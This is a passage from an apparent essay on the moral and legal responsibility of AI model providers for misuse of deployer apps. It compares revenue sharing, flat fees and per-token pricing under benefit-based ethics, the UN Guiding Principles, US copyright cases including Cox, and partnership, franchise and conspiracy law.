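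Butt developed the limits in this conclusion in reply to the philosopher Robert Fullinwider, who imagines that your neighbour has paid a builder to resurface his driveway. An enemy of the neighbour switches the instructions, and the builder resurfaces yours instead. Fullinwider thinks paying the neighbour would be generous but not obligatory. Butt replies that the example is persuasive only because it seems to demand the full price. If the work cost £500 and you would gladly have paid £200 for it, you can give the neighbour £200 and be no worse off than before.

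These limits leave the colleague in the Penpal case with very little. The man himself should pay first. If he doesn't, the provider owes her at most what it gained from his subscription, which at a 20 percent share is $2 a month less the cost of running the model. It owes even that only if he subscribed in order to imitate her. If he would have subscribed anyway and chatted harmlessly, the provider gained nothing from the wrong and owes her nothing on this argument, however badly she was hurt.

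The form of payment affects how much a provider gains from misuse, but often in a way that weakens the case for singling out revenue sharing. In the earlier example, heavy users who misuse the app bring in more under a token fee than under revenue sharing. If gaining from wrongs creates the duty, the provider that charges a token fee owes more.

### From innocent gains to chosen ones

Duus-Otterström (2017) reports that many philosophers now accept some version of Butt's principle. Butt writes mainly about people who receive benefits involuntarily, whereas a provider signed a contract and can end it. Even Fullinwider allows that people who knowingly and voluntarily benefit from a wrong may be less than innocent, and that it may be fair to make them bear some of the cost.

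The philosopher Avia Pasternak develops this thought in an article on voluntary benefits. According to Lawford-Smith, Pasternak thinks innocent beneficiaries should give up their gains, but others may owe the victim more than they gained. This can happen when they know about the benefit, seek it out, want it, or fail to avoid it when they could do so without unreasonable sacrifice.

The colleague has a much stronger claim under Pasternak's conditions. Suppose she sends the provider the transcripts and identifies the account, and the provider keeps collecting its $2 a month. It now knows what it is being paid for and could avoid the gain by closing one account, so its debt to her may exceed the few dollars it received. The same conditions could apply before she writes, if an inexpensive and reliable check would have found the account. But they apply equally to a provider that charges by the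 token. The percentage makes a difference only if it is evidence that the provider sought out the benefit, as it would by bargaining for a higher cut of a tier designed for abuse.

Barry and Wiens (2014) are less willing to base duties on benefit alone. They object that earlier arguments neglected cases where it is implausible that beneficiaries owe the victims anything. In their view, innocent beneficiaries acquire duties when receiving and keeping the benefit helps to sustain the wrongful harm, which makes the duty depend on something closer to contribution. The $2 in the provider's account doesn't keep the transcripts online or generate new ones, but the service the provider supplies in return may well do so. *The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice* (2014) similarly concludes that benefiting creates a strong duty to compensate victims only when other factors are present.

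### Does the argument from benefit survive its critics?

David Hume raised an old objection when a contractor billed him for repairs made to his house without his consent. Hume protested that if he had to pay, tradesmen could go around Edinburgh mending whatever they liked and charging the owners. Butt, whose paper *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable* takes its title from Hume's complaint, agrees that nobody should be able to impose a benefit and then use the courts to collect. But what a beneficiary morally owes the victim of a wrong is a separate question. Hume's objection is weak in a provider's case anyway, because the provider chose to accept Penpal's money.

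Butt also changes the driveway example to make refusal look worse. A neighbour pays £1,000 to have her hedge cut into the shape of a peacock, and an enemy redirects the gardener to your hedge. You had wanted the same peacock at the same price, but you forgot to post the letter ordering it. You come home delighted and answer a knock at the door with the £1,000 in an envelope. The neighbour explains what happened and asks for the money.

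Many people will feel that you should hand it over, but Butt reports that audiences divide sharply over such examples, with some strongly denying the duty. Such divided intuitions are a weak basis for a demanding duty on companies. Butt's fallback is that refusing might be blameworthy even if it breaches no obligation, much as we would despise a man who watched a child drown within arm's reach, whether or not the child had a right to be rescued.

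It is harder to explain why it should matter that the gain came from a *wrong*. Suppose that an earthquake had diverted the island's river. The victim would be just as hungry and her neighbour's extra 200 kilos just as unearned. If the neighbour should still share them, good luck explains the duty without any appeal to wrongdoing. Butt would answer that condemning an injustice commits us to reversing it, and that an earthquake is not an injustice. This explains why there might be an additional reason to share after a theft, but I doubt it shows that the reason is strong, because someone who would give up the 200 kilos after a theft but keep them after an earthquake seems to care more about where the food came from than about who is starving.

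Basing the duty on benefit is also somewhat unfair between victims. Suppose one man uses a paid app to humiliate a woman, and another man does the same to a different woman with a free app whose provider gains nothing. If benefit creates the duty, only the first woman has a claim on a provider, even though both have an equally strong interest in having someone look for the men responsible.

Butt admits that it is often hard to establish what a benefit is worth to the person who receives it, because they can always say that they preferred their old driveway. Companies avoid much of this problem because their gains are in money, which is easier to assess than a householder's tastes. It is harder to know where the chain of beneficiaries ends, since the cloud company, the bank that processes the subscriptions and Penpal's landlord may all receive some of the man's $10. Butt suggests that the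 duty is clearest for people whom the wrongdoer meant to benefit, but the man with the transcripts surely didn't mean to enrich an AI company.

### Four duties that are easy to run together

People who say a provider shouldn't profit from abuse may want it to do different things. It could *give up the gain*, handing over the $2 a month. It could *compensate* the colleague for her loss, which might run to thousands of dollars. It could *stop dealing* with the man, or with Penpal altogether. Or it could *police* use and look for others like him. The arguments from complicity and benefit support these duties to different degrees.

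| Duty | Support from complicity | Support from benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Give up the gain | Little, since an unpaid accomplice is still an accomplice | Strong, up to the net gain |
| Compensate | Strong where the provider is to blame | Up to the gain, or more if the provider chose to benefit |
| Stop dealing | Strong if there is no other way to stop contributing | Limited to avoiding gains it knows about |
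| Police | Strong where the provider should know that it may be contributing | Limited to finding out what it gained and whom it owes |

The entries for complicity involve some guesswork, because theories of complicity focus on blame. Lawford-Smith points out that Lepora and Goodin grade complicity in great detail without explaining what a complicit person should then do. She doubts that stopping, the obvious answer, is always reasonable for shoppers, who often can't tell which products came from sweatshops and may have no clean alternative. People who can't avoid complicity should instead do something to reduce the injustice.

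A provider faces a similar problem. It could end its part in the abuse on Penpal by cutting off the whole app, but 98,000 harmless subscribers would lose their companions. If it can find the misusers, it can stop contributing to their wrongs and keep serving everyone else. So the argument from complicity supports policing as an alternative to cutting off the app. The argument depends on the provider having some reason to suspect misuse and some means of detecting it, since nobody is to blame for a contribution they couldn't reasonably have discovered.

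The argument from benefit also supports policing, though less directly. Butt thinks that people should actively examine where their advantages came from. A provider that took this seriously would have to investigate its own income, and would probably discover some abuse. But it could then add up its past gains from harassment and send the money to the victims without doing anything to stop current harassers.

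### Two landlords and a generous provider

Changing one feature of a case at a time helps to show which argument supports a duty. Suppose two landlords let identical halls to identical nightclubs that sell alcohol to fifteen-year-olds. One landlord charges a fixed rent of $10,000 a month. The other takes 10 percent of the bar's monthly revenue of $100,000, so he also receives $10,000. Children account for $15,000 of each bar's monthly sales. Both landlords know this and could end their leases.

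The landlord on percentage rent gains $1,500 a month from the sales to children. The landlord on fixed rent gains nothing from them, as long as his club could pay the rent without them. Under the argument from benefit, the two kinds of rent do differ in this case, since only the first landlord has money to give up. If the club on fixed rent would close without its underage customers, though, that landlord's whole $10,000 depends on them, and he has gained far more than the first. But both landlords provide the hall and know the same facts, so they contribute equally. I can't see why only one of them should have to make sure that the barman checks ages.

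Many people will still feel that the landlord on percentage rent should do more. This may be partly because such landlords usually see the accounts and visit more often, though the example rules that out. Copyright law has a similar comparison, involving landlords and dance halls, in which the landlord's control matters as well as the money. People may also suspect the landlords' motives. If both ignore the children, it is easy to believe that the one on percentage rent is greedy and the other is lazy. Greed may make the failure more blameworthy, but both landlords have failed to do the same thing.

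A provider that receives 20 percent of Penpal's $1 million a month could forgo its profit by paying the entire $200,000 to people whom subscribers have wronged. If each of the 2,000 misusers has one victim, each victim would get $100 a month. This is much more than Butt's principle requires, because most of the $200,000 came from harmless subscriptions. But the provider could do all this without trying to find the misusers, and its model would go on writing their transcripts.

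The colleague could fairly say that she would rather have the man stopped than receive $100 a month. If she is right that the provider still owes it to her to stop him, that duty can't come from holding the proceeds, because the provider no longer holds any. It must come from what the provider continues to do or could prevent. Conversely, a provider that finds and removes nearly all the misusers but keeps $2 from one it missed may owe somebody $2, yet it has done most of what we would want from it.

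### The UN's three categories

The UN's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* make similar distinctions between *causing* harm to people's rights, *contributing* to it, and being *directly linked* to it through a business relationship. The principles, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are not binding law, but they set out what the UN expects of every business.

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a company that causes or contributes to harm should stop doing so and help provide a remedy. If the harm is only linked to its products or services, the company should try to prevent or reduce it but need not provide the remedy itself. Its response should depend partly on its *leverage*, meaning its ability to change the wrongdoer's conduct. A company without enough leverage should try to get more. If it can't, it should consider ending the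 relationship, taking into account any harm that leaving would do.

The provider of Penpal's model is at least directly linked to what happened to the colleague. There is a good case that it also contributed, since its model composed the text, and a stronger one if the provider ignored warnings. A revenue share doesn't by itself move the provider from one category to another. The official commentary mentions profit only to warn that people may *perceive* a company as complicit if it appears to benefit from someone else's abuse. This is closer to a warning about reputation than to a separate ground of responsibility.

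Under the Principles, all companies should also carry out *due diligence*, a continuing effort to identify harms they might be involved in, act on them and check whether the action worked. This is the closest thing in the Principles to a duty to police. It covers harms that are merely linked to a company as well as those it causes, whether or not the company profited from them. How much a company must do depends on factors such as its size and the severity of the risk.

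The UN human rights office's B-Tech project, which applies the Principles to technology companies, covers risks arising from a company's business model. A provider following that approach would have to ask whether its own prices reward abuse. In Penpal's case, the provider should probably start with the token fee, because the people who misuse Penpal are its heaviest users.

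## How does copyright law treat a percentage, a flat fee and a usage-based fee?

Whether a company is vicariously liable for copyright infringement depends partly on how it earns money. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit explained in *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications* (2024) that the rule grew out of employers' liability for what their employees do, and that courts later extended it to businesses with similar control over people they don't employ. A copyright owner has to prove that the company had such control and that it profited directly from the infringement.

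Under the moral argument from benefit, an innocent beneficiary owed no more than it had gained, but a vicarious infringer who profits from infringement can owe far more. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a copyright owner can choose damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without proving any particular loss.

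Copyright would give little help to the colleague whom a Penpal subscriber imitated, because it doesn't protect a person's name, job or turns of phrase. It would do more for a novelist whose books the model has memorised, if some subscribers got their characters to write out whole chapters. If a court treated those subscribers as the infringers, whether the provider had to pay her could depend on its contract with Penpal.

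### The record counter and the dance hall

The leading case on percentages is *Shapiro, Bernstein & Co. v. H. L. Green Co.*, from 1963. A department store let another business run a record counter on its premises, and that business sold bootlegs. The store kept the ultimate right to supervise the business and its staff. It also took a percentage of every sale, bootleg or legitimate, which gave it "a most definite financial interest" in the infringing sales. The court held the store liable.

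A provider that takes a share of Penpal's subscription revenue differs from the store, which made money on every bootleg sold. A Penpal subscriber pays $10 a month whether he has his character write out a copyrighted chapter or only wants someone to talk to, so the provider's 20 percent is $2 either way. If Penpal instead charged $3 for each story its characters wrote, the provider would get 60 cents every time a subscriber ordered a copyrighted chapter, and its position would look much more like the store's.

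The court in *Shapiro* also compared a landlord with a dance hall owner, and the Fourth Circuit notes that judges still use the comparison. The landlord charges a fixed rent, doesn't supervise the tenant, and isn't liable if the tenant infringes a copyright while living there. The dance hall owner hires a band and controls the premises. If the band plays songs without permission, the music brings in customers and money, so the owner may be liable.

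Control and money both differ in the comparison, so it can't show how much either matters alone. The comparison also doesn't depend on a percentage, because the dance hall could pay the band a fixed wage, charge the same entrance fee every night, and still profit from the songs that drew customers.

### When infringement draws the customers

Later courts adopted the idea that a business can profit from infringement that attracts customers. In *Fonovisa v. Cherry Auction* (1996), vendors at a swap meet, a kind of flea market, sold pirated recordings. The operator took no commission on their sales but earned money from admission, parking and refreshments. The Ninth Circuit held that this was enough for the case to proceed because the cheap recordings were a "draw" for customers.

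The file-sharing service Napster could also be liable without taking a commission. The Ninth Circuit found in 2001 that more pirated music attracted more users, and that Napster's future revenue depended on having more of them. The court came close to describing a duty to police when it wrote that Napster could be vicariously liable if it "fails to affirmatively use its ability to patrol its system" (quoted in Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*).

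America Online (AOL), a subscription internet service, fared better in *Ellison v. Robertson* (2004). Its subscribers could reach a forum containing pirated material, and access to forums in general helped to sell subscriptions. But the Ninth Circuit held that no jury could find a direct financial benefit, because there was no evidence that anyone had joined for the pirated material or left when AOL blocked it.

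The novelist would therefore want to know why people subscribe to Penpal. Advertisements promising free bestsellers would help her case, as would a wave of cancellations after Penpal blocked the chapters. She would also have to show that the benefit reached the provider of Penpal's model, because the stolen chapters draw customers to Penpal rather than to the provider.

A revenue share makes that easier to show. If 1,000 people subscribe for the chapters, Penpal takes in another $10,000 a month and the provider gets $2,000 of it. A provider that charges by the token might get $1,420, based on the $1.42 of monthly use per subscriber calculated earlier. One with a flat fee gets nothing extra until the contract comes up for renewal. A percentage isn't necessary for liability, but it can give the provider a share of the deployer's profits from infringement.

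### Are tokens like bytes?

Internet companies feared in the 1990s that they would have to pay for everything their users copied. Congress responded in 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, or DMCA, which includes *safe harbours*, rules that protect online services that meet certain conditions from damages. A company that hosts its users' material loses this protection if it receives a "financial benefit directly attributable to the infringing activity" and has the right and ability to control that activity.

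In *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998* (1998), the Senate Judiciary Committee wanted courts to use common sense and look at the facts when deciding whether a provider receives such a benefit. A legitimate business generally wouldn't receive one if infringers made the same kind of payment as everyone else. Set-up fees and flat periodic payments therefore wouldn't count, and neither would charges based on message length, such as a price "per number of bytes", or on connection time. All these fees would count, however, "where the value of the service lies in providing access to infringing material".

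A byte is a unit of computer data, enough to store one letter of English. Bytes and tokens both measure volume regardless of content, and a service that charges by either earns more when its users copy more. The committee still excluded fees per byte. If the same reasoning covers tokens, a provider that charges by the token doesn't normally profit directly from the novelist's chapters, even though each one adds to the bill.

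The committee didn't discuss percentages. A share of Penpal's subscription revenue might pass the committee's test, since subscribers who infringe pay on the same terms as those who don't. If people bought an app mainly to read pirated novels, the exception would probably apply to both a share of the app's revenue and the token fees from it.

The analogy is weakest on what the customer pays for. A network that charges by the byte carries a file that already exists, while an AI provider charges for having its model write out the chapter. A chapter of 5,000 words is about 30,000 characters, or 7,500 tokens at Google's estimate of four characters each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 would produce it for 7.5 cents. Though small, that charge is the price of making the infringing copy, which seems closer to the store's cut of a bootleg record than to a delivery charge.

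The difference also matters under the DMCA. The hosting safe harbour covers material stored "at the direction of a user", and the committee wrote that it doesn't cover information that is on a system through the company's own acts or decisions. The safe harbour for networks covers companies that transmit what users choose without changing the content. A model's answer fits neither description well. The provider could argue that the subscriber directed the output by asking for chapter one, but the subscriber didn't supply the words.

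The committee was also interpreting a defence, not defining vicarious liability, and it warned that a company outside the safe harbour isn't necessarily an infringer. Even so, the judges in *Ellison* used the passage's rule on flat fees, and its exception, to decide whether AOL was vicariously liable. Another court could apply the sentence about bytes to a provider that charges by the token. But if the court decides that the model itself made the unlawful copy, the novelist may be able to sue the provider for direct infringement without having to prove anything about its income.

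Where the safe harbour applies, a hosting company doesn't have to monitor its service or look for infringement to keep its protection, but it must act on notices and on signs that would make infringement obvious to a reasonable person.

### Cox's flat fees

In 2013 and 2014, an anti-piracy company sent the internet provider Cox Communications 163,148 notices that Cox subscribers were sharing music illegally. Cox had a thirteen-strike policy under which it ignored the first complaint. It accepted no more than 600 notices a day from the record industry's association, and it reset the strikes of subscribers it cut off and later reinstated. Over the two years it terminated 32 subscribers for breaking its acceptable use policy, which forbids infringement among other things, and more than 600,000 for not paying.

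Sony and other music companies sued Cox for vicarious and contributory infringement. The jury found Cox liable for both, covering 10,017 works, and awarded $1 billion.

The Fourth Circuit reversed the vicarious liability verdict against Cox in 2024 because its subscribers paid flat fees "no matter what they did online". Cox would have earned the same if they had all stopped infringing. Sony had evidence that Cox kept repeat infringers for their money, including a message in which an employee proposed giving a customer one more chance because "he pays 317.63 a month". The judges thought this showed only that Cox profited from selling internet access. The message would count heavily against Cox under the moral view that people owe more when they knowingly keep a benefit they could avoid, but under this legal test it didn't show a direct benefit from infringement.

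Sony also argued that piracy drew customers to Cox. About 13 percent of Cox's traffic was peer-to-peer file sharing, and more than 99 percent of that was infringing. But people need the internet for many reasons, and Sony couldn't show that anyone had chosen Cox to pirate its music.

Sony also relied on Cox's tiered pricing. Residential subscribers with 20 or more notices paid more per month on average than those with one or two, and Cox had advertised its speeds by how quickly a customer could download songs. The judges replied that people also buy fast connections to stream films legally, play games, or serve a large household. Sony's own expert didn't claim to know why any customer had bought a higher tier. A correlation between infringement and revenue was not enough, because Sony had to show that the infringement caused customers to pay more.

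The reasoning protects a provider that charges a flat fee, but it doesn't easily extend to every contract Penpal might sign. The table shows what the provider would earn from one stolen chapter.

| How Penpal pays | Provider's extra income from the chapter | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | None | *Cox* |
| 20% of a $10 monthly subscription | None | *Cox*, unless the chapters draw subscribers |
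| 20% of a $3 charge per story | 60 cents | *Shapiro* |
| By the token, on Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7.5 cents | Unsettled |

The token fee is the hard case because a provider that charges by the token can't say, as Cox could, that its income wouldn't fall if infringement stopped. Its best answer is the Senate committee's view of fees charged by the byte. If that argument failed and the provider also had enough control to be liable, the minimum damages of $750 for one novel would be 10,000 times the 7.5 cents it received.

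Sony asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that other appeals courts require less. Its question, which Ochoa quotes, was whether a defendant must expect to profit from the act of infringement itself or only from "the enterprise in which infringement occurs". *Fonovisa* gives Sony some support, since the operator earned its parking fees from the whole market. A House committee's 1976 comment on public performances, which allowed "either direct or indirect benefit", also supports Sony. But *Ellison* came from the same court as *Fonovisa* and depended on whether piracy had attracted or kept subscribers, so the disagreement may be narrower than Sony suggested.

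If Sony is right, the form of payment hardly matters, because a provider expects to gain from Penpal's business whether it takes a percentage, a flat fee or a price per token. The distinctions in the table matter only under the stricter test, which requires the plaintiff to trace the money to the infringement. The Supreme Court declined to hear the question on 30 June 2025, so courts outside the Fourth Circuit can still answer it differently.

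### What the Supreme Court changed

The Supreme Court agreed to hear Cox's appeal on contributory infringement. For more than 50 years, appeals courts had held companies liable if they knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. The Fourth Circuit had applied that rule and upheld the contributory verdict because Cox knew which accounts were infringing and kept serving them to avoid losing revenue.

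All nine justices voted to reverse on 25 March 2026. Justice Thomas wrote for seven of them that a company is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the company induced infringement by actively encouraging it, as Grokster had done by promoting its file-sharing software to former Napster users. The owner can also prove it by showing that the company offered a service "tailored to" infringement, meaning one without substantial or commercially significant lawful uses. Cox had done neither, since it sent warnings and sold ordinary internet access.

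Under this rule, a provider can know that Penpal's subscribers are copying novels and keep supplying the model without becoming contributorily liable. How it charges doesn't matter either, unless the price is evidence of its intent. In *Grokster* (2005), the company's software showed advertisements, so more use meant more revenue. The Supreme Court treated this advertising model as one sign of unlawful purpose, along with the company's pursuit of Napster's users and its failure to develop filters. A provider that negotiated a higher percentage of a Penpal tier called "Free Bestsellers" would give the novelist similar evidence.

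Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed the law for no good reason. They would have kept liability for aiding and abetting. They thought Cox lacked the necessary intent because a notice identified only a connection, so Cox couldn't tell who in a household, let alone in a hospital or university residence, had infringed. A provider that could trace the chapters to one subscriber and kept serving him might not have this excuse. Under the majority's rule, such knowledge would not be enough to make the provider liable, however precise it was.

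The Court did not change the vicarious test because only Sony's petition raised it. Ochoa, a law professor, expects copyright owners to bring more vicarious claims now, though he thinks an honest reading of *Cox* should make those claims equally doubtful against internet providers. He also notes that most courts find enough control whenever a company can cut off an infringer's access, and believes Cox would probably have lost if Sony had proved a financial benefit. Where courts take that view of control, the outcome is likely to depend on whether the copyright owner can prove a financial benefit.

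Providers' usage policies give them a right to cut off deployers, and a case about film software suggests how much that right can matter for copyright liability. Disney hired a contractor that used another company's technology without permission. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Rearden, LLC v. Walt Disney Pictures*, the contract let Disney supervise the work and end the agreement for copyright infringement, and Disney's representatives attended the sessions where the contractor used the software. A jury found Disney vicariously liable and awarded $250,658. The trial judge set the verdict aside for lack of evidence that Disney had the practical ability to supervise the infringement, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling, as Loeb & Loeb's *Rearden v. TWDC Enterprises 18 Corp* (2025) reports. A provider, however, is rarely present when Penpal's subscribers use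 the service, and the same court had earlier refused to hold Visa liable for websites whose card payments it processed. A contractual right to terminate may therefore not always be enough to make a provider liable.

### Claims against AI companies after Cox

Contributory infringement claims against AI companies began to fail within months of *Cox*. The *New York Times*, the *Daily News* and other publishers had accused OpenAI and Microsoft of contributing to infringement by people who used their models. After the ruling, the publishers agreed to drop the claims that rested on material contribution. *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), a post on the AI copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reports that the judge dismissed those claims permanently and refused to let the *Times* and the *Daily News* add new theories against Microsoft.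 Because the publishers had given up the old claims, he didn't have to decide how far *Cox* protects a model's provider.

Claims that fit the Supreme Court's two categories have done better. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors sued the chip company over a toolkit for building language models. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) explains that the authors targeted scripts in the toolkit that allegedly downloaded and prepared a dataset containing pirated books, rather than the whole toolkit, which has many lawful uses. In May 2026 the judge found it plausible that those scripts had no lawful use. By the same logic, a model's many lawful uses wouldn't necessarily protect a provider that also supplied Penpal with a tool for extracting novels.

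The rule on inducement came up in a case against the Chinese company MiniMax. It had advertised its image and video generator, Hailuo, as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and promoted it with pictures of characters owned by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) reports that the judge let the studios' contributory infringement claim go ahead because the advertising could amount to encouragement. Their direct infringement claim also went ahead.

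At least one judge has read *Cox* more narrowly. A photographer says he sent Twitter more than 100 notices about his pictures and it did nothing. The judge let the case continue, reasoning that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. This is hard to reconcile with the majority opinion, which required inducement or a service tailored to infringement, because ignoring a notice is neither. All these decisions came early in their cases, when judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true.

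The ruling that bears most directly on pricing predates the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox*. Music publishers led by Concord say that users get Anthropic's Claude to reproduce their song lyrics. Judge Eumi Lee dismissed their vicarious claim in March 2025 because they hadn't identified specific infringements by users, but she had already accepted their account of Anthropic's financial benefit, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic scores dismissal of secondary liability, DMCA CMI claims of Concord Music* (2025). The publishers amended their complaint, and in October the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025) let the claim proceed.

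The publishers alleged that Anthropic earns money each time a user asks for their lyrics and "is paid again every time its Claude API generates output" that copies them. They also alleged that lyrics draw customers, because Claude would be less popular without the large body of text that includes them. Judge Lee found these allegations sufficient at that stage. Anthropic had challenged only the financial element, so she didn't have to consider whether Anthropic could control its users.

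Her decision suggests that a usage-based fee can satisfy the money test without any share of revenue. But she relied on the fees and the draw together, and in the October order she didn't discuss the Senate committee's view of per-byte fees. Evidence of a draw may also be hard to find, because Claude's customers may value the whole body of text without having chosen Claude for its lyrics, much as Cox's customers valued internet access without having chosen Cox for piracy.

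The same order shows how policing could count against a provider under the old contributory rule. Anthropic had built filters to stop Claude from reproducing lyrics, and the publishers alleged that the filters alerted it whenever someone asked for them. Judge Lee found it plausible, on this allegation, that Anthropic knew of specific infringements. After *Cox*, such knowledge alone no longer makes a company contributorily liable, so a provider has less reason to worry that its filters will alert it to infringement.

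The music publishers brought a second suit against Anthropic in January 2026 and later withdrew its vicarious claim, keeping the right to bring it again. Wieduwilt's *Music publishers drop vicarious claim against Anthropic after Cox ruling* attributes the withdrawal to the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox*, even though the justices hadn't ruled on vicarious liability. Disney and Warner Bros. have kept their vicarious claims against the image generator Midjourney. MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026) reports that when Midjourney invoked *Cox*, the studios replied in August 2026 that its motion didn't address their vicarious theory.

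## When does other law hold a supplier or partner liable because it profits?

The colleague whom a Penpal subscriber imitated can't rely on copyright law, so any claim against the provider would have to rest on other law. US law has rules for business partners, franchisors, suppliers to criminals, companies that help terrorists, and anyone who benefits from human trafficking. Money matters under most of these rules, but usually as evidence of something else, such as a shared purpose. Only partnership law has a rule about which amount a percentage share is calculated from.

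### Partnership

For more than sixty years, English courts made people who shared a business's profits pay its debts. In *Waugh v. Carver* (1793), ship agents in different ports ran separate businesses but agreed by contract to share some of their earnings and not each other's losses. A creditor sued them together as partners and won. The judges reasoned that creditors rely on a business's profits for payment, so anyone who takes a share of the profits takes it from the creditors and must share the losses.

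The reasoning is odd, because a business has no profit until it has covered its costs. Someone who shares in revenue takes money before anybody knows whether the business can pay its bills, and so does more to deprive creditors than someone who waits for a profit.

In *Cox v. Hickman* (1860), the House of Lords ended the rule. The owners of a failing ironworks had handed it to trustees, who ran it and were to pay its old creditors out of the profits. A supplier then tried to make two of those creditors pay the ironworks' new debts. The Lords refused, because the creditors were only recovering what they were owed and the business was not theirs. In the Lords' view, a partner is someone on whose behalf others carry on the business, and a share of the profits is only evidence of that.

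Most US states have adopted some version of the Revised Uniform Partnership Act. Under the Act, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners, whether or not they meant to be. The Act presumes that anyone who receives a share of the profits is a partner, unless the payment is for something like rent, wages, a debt or an independent contractor's services. Sharing gross returns, the money that comes in before costs, doesn't by itself create a partnership.

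Suppose Penpal takes in $1 million in a month, pays the provider 20 percent of it and spends $900,000 on everything else. The provider receives $200,000 while Penpal loses $100,000. If the provider took 20 percent of the profits instead, it would get $20,000, and it would get nothing in a month when Penpal's other costs reached $1 million. The legal distinction makes sense because co-owners normally lose money when costs rise, while a provider paid out of revenue still receives the same amount. The stake in customers' drug discoveries that OpenAI's finance chief suggested in Davos could be a royalty on sales, which is a share of gross returns, or a true share of profits, which would raise the presumption of partnership.

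Even a provider that took a share of profits could argue that the money was payment for its services. Courts have also let people who take a share of profits supervise a business a good deal without becoming partners. In *Martin v. Peyton* (1927), three financiers lent a struggling New York brokerage securities worth $2.5 million in return for 40 percent of its profits, up to $500,000. They could inspect the books and veto risky deals, but they couldn't start a transaction or commit the firm to one. New York's highest court held that they were lenders protecting a loan, not partners.

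If the provider and Penpal were partners, each would be liable for all of the business's obligations. If Penpal had carelessly ignored the colleague's complaints and a court awarded her $100,000 that Penpal couldn't pay, she could collect the whole sum from the provider, not just 20 percent of it. But she would still need to show a wrong by the business, because partners are liable for what they and their employees do in running it. The man who posted the transcripts is a customer, so his act alone wouldn't make the partners liable.

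### Franchising

A franchisor licenses its brand and methods to an independent business, the franchisee, usually for an upfront fee and a royalty, which is a share of the franchisee's gross revenue. Courts therefore have long experience with revenue sharing, and they don't treat the royalty as a sufficient reason to hold the franchisor liable for the franchisee's wrongs. They usually ask how much control the franchisor had over the activity that caused the harm.

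The California Supreme Court took this approach in *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014). Taylor Patterson, a teenager who worked at a franchised Domino's, alleged that an assistant manager had sexually harassed her, and sued both Domino's and the franchisee. Domino's had detailed rules for making and delivering pizza, but the franchisee hired and disciplined his own staff. The court held that Domino's would be liable only if it had kept or assumed general control over matters such as hiring, supervision, discipline and the staff's daily conduct. A Domino's representative had told the franchisee to get rid of the assistant manager. Four of the seven justices thought this fell short of general control, so Domino's won.

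On this reasoning, a provider doesn't control how Penpal deals with abusive subscribers just because it decides how fast its model answers and how Penpal can use its name. The provider's usage policy comes closer to that kind of control, since it forbids the harassment itself. But Domino's had standards too, so the provider would probably have to go further, for example by deciding with Penpal which subscribers to warn or ban.

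That is a problem for anyone who wants providers to police use, because close supervision is also evidence of control. The International Franchise Association's *Joint Liability Standards* (2025) describes franchisors as "walking a tightrope" between keeping their product uniform and staying out of franchisees' employment decisions. A provider that helped run Penpal's moderation would have to strike a similar balance.

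### Conspiracy and the "stake in the venture"

A criminal conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, but a supplier usually agrees only to a sale. Prosecutors therefore have to show from the circumstances that the supplier meant to help the crime and didn't merely know about it. The supplier's earnings can be part of that evidence.

In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), a mail-order drug company sold morphine to John Tate, a doctor in a small South Carolina town who was supplying it illegally. Federal narcotics officials had told the company that an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. By late 1939 the company was sending Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine as an average doctor needed. It also offered discounts for large orders.

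The Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction. The justices found that it had encouraged the illegal trade, which went beyond knowing about it and being indifferent. They added that the company had a "stake in the venture", which was relevant even if it might not be essential. That stake was the income from sales so large that they made sense only if Tate kept breaking the law; the company took no percentage of what he earned. Three years earlier, in *United States v. Falcone*, the Court had cleared people who sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers. It distinguished that case because anyone may buy sugar, whereas the law restricts morphine because of the harm it can do.

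*People v. Lauria* (1967), a California case, is more useful for an ordinary service. Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes, one of whom paid for 500 calls a month. "As long as they pay their bills we tolerate them," he told the police. The court set out several circumstances in which a jury could infer from such knowledge that a supplier intended to help:

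- The supplier has a stake in the venture, as when a landlord charges prostitutes an inflated rent.
- The goods or services have no legitimate use.
- The volume of business is far out of proportion to any legitimate demand, or illegal use accounts for a large part of the supplier's sales.

The court threw out the case against Lauria. He had charged the normal price for a service with many lawful uses, and the prosecution had no evidence of an unusual volume of business.

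An inflated price matters because the excess is payment for the illegal use. If prostitutes pay $300 for a room that anyone else could rent for $100, the landlord gets the extra $200 only because of what they do there. A provider that takes 20 percent from every deployer earns no such excess. It would if it took 20 percent of Penpal's ordinary subscriptions but 40 percent of a $50 tier for imitating real people, while supplying the same model for both. The provider would then earn $20 from each subscriber to that tier, $10 more than at its usual rate, and would have to explain the extra $10.

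*Lauria* also suggested that knowledge alone might be enough when the crime is very serious. The court wrote that people have a much stronger duty to dissociate themselves from felonies than from petty offences. This duty depends on how serious the crime is, regardless of what the supplier charges.

### Aiding and abetting

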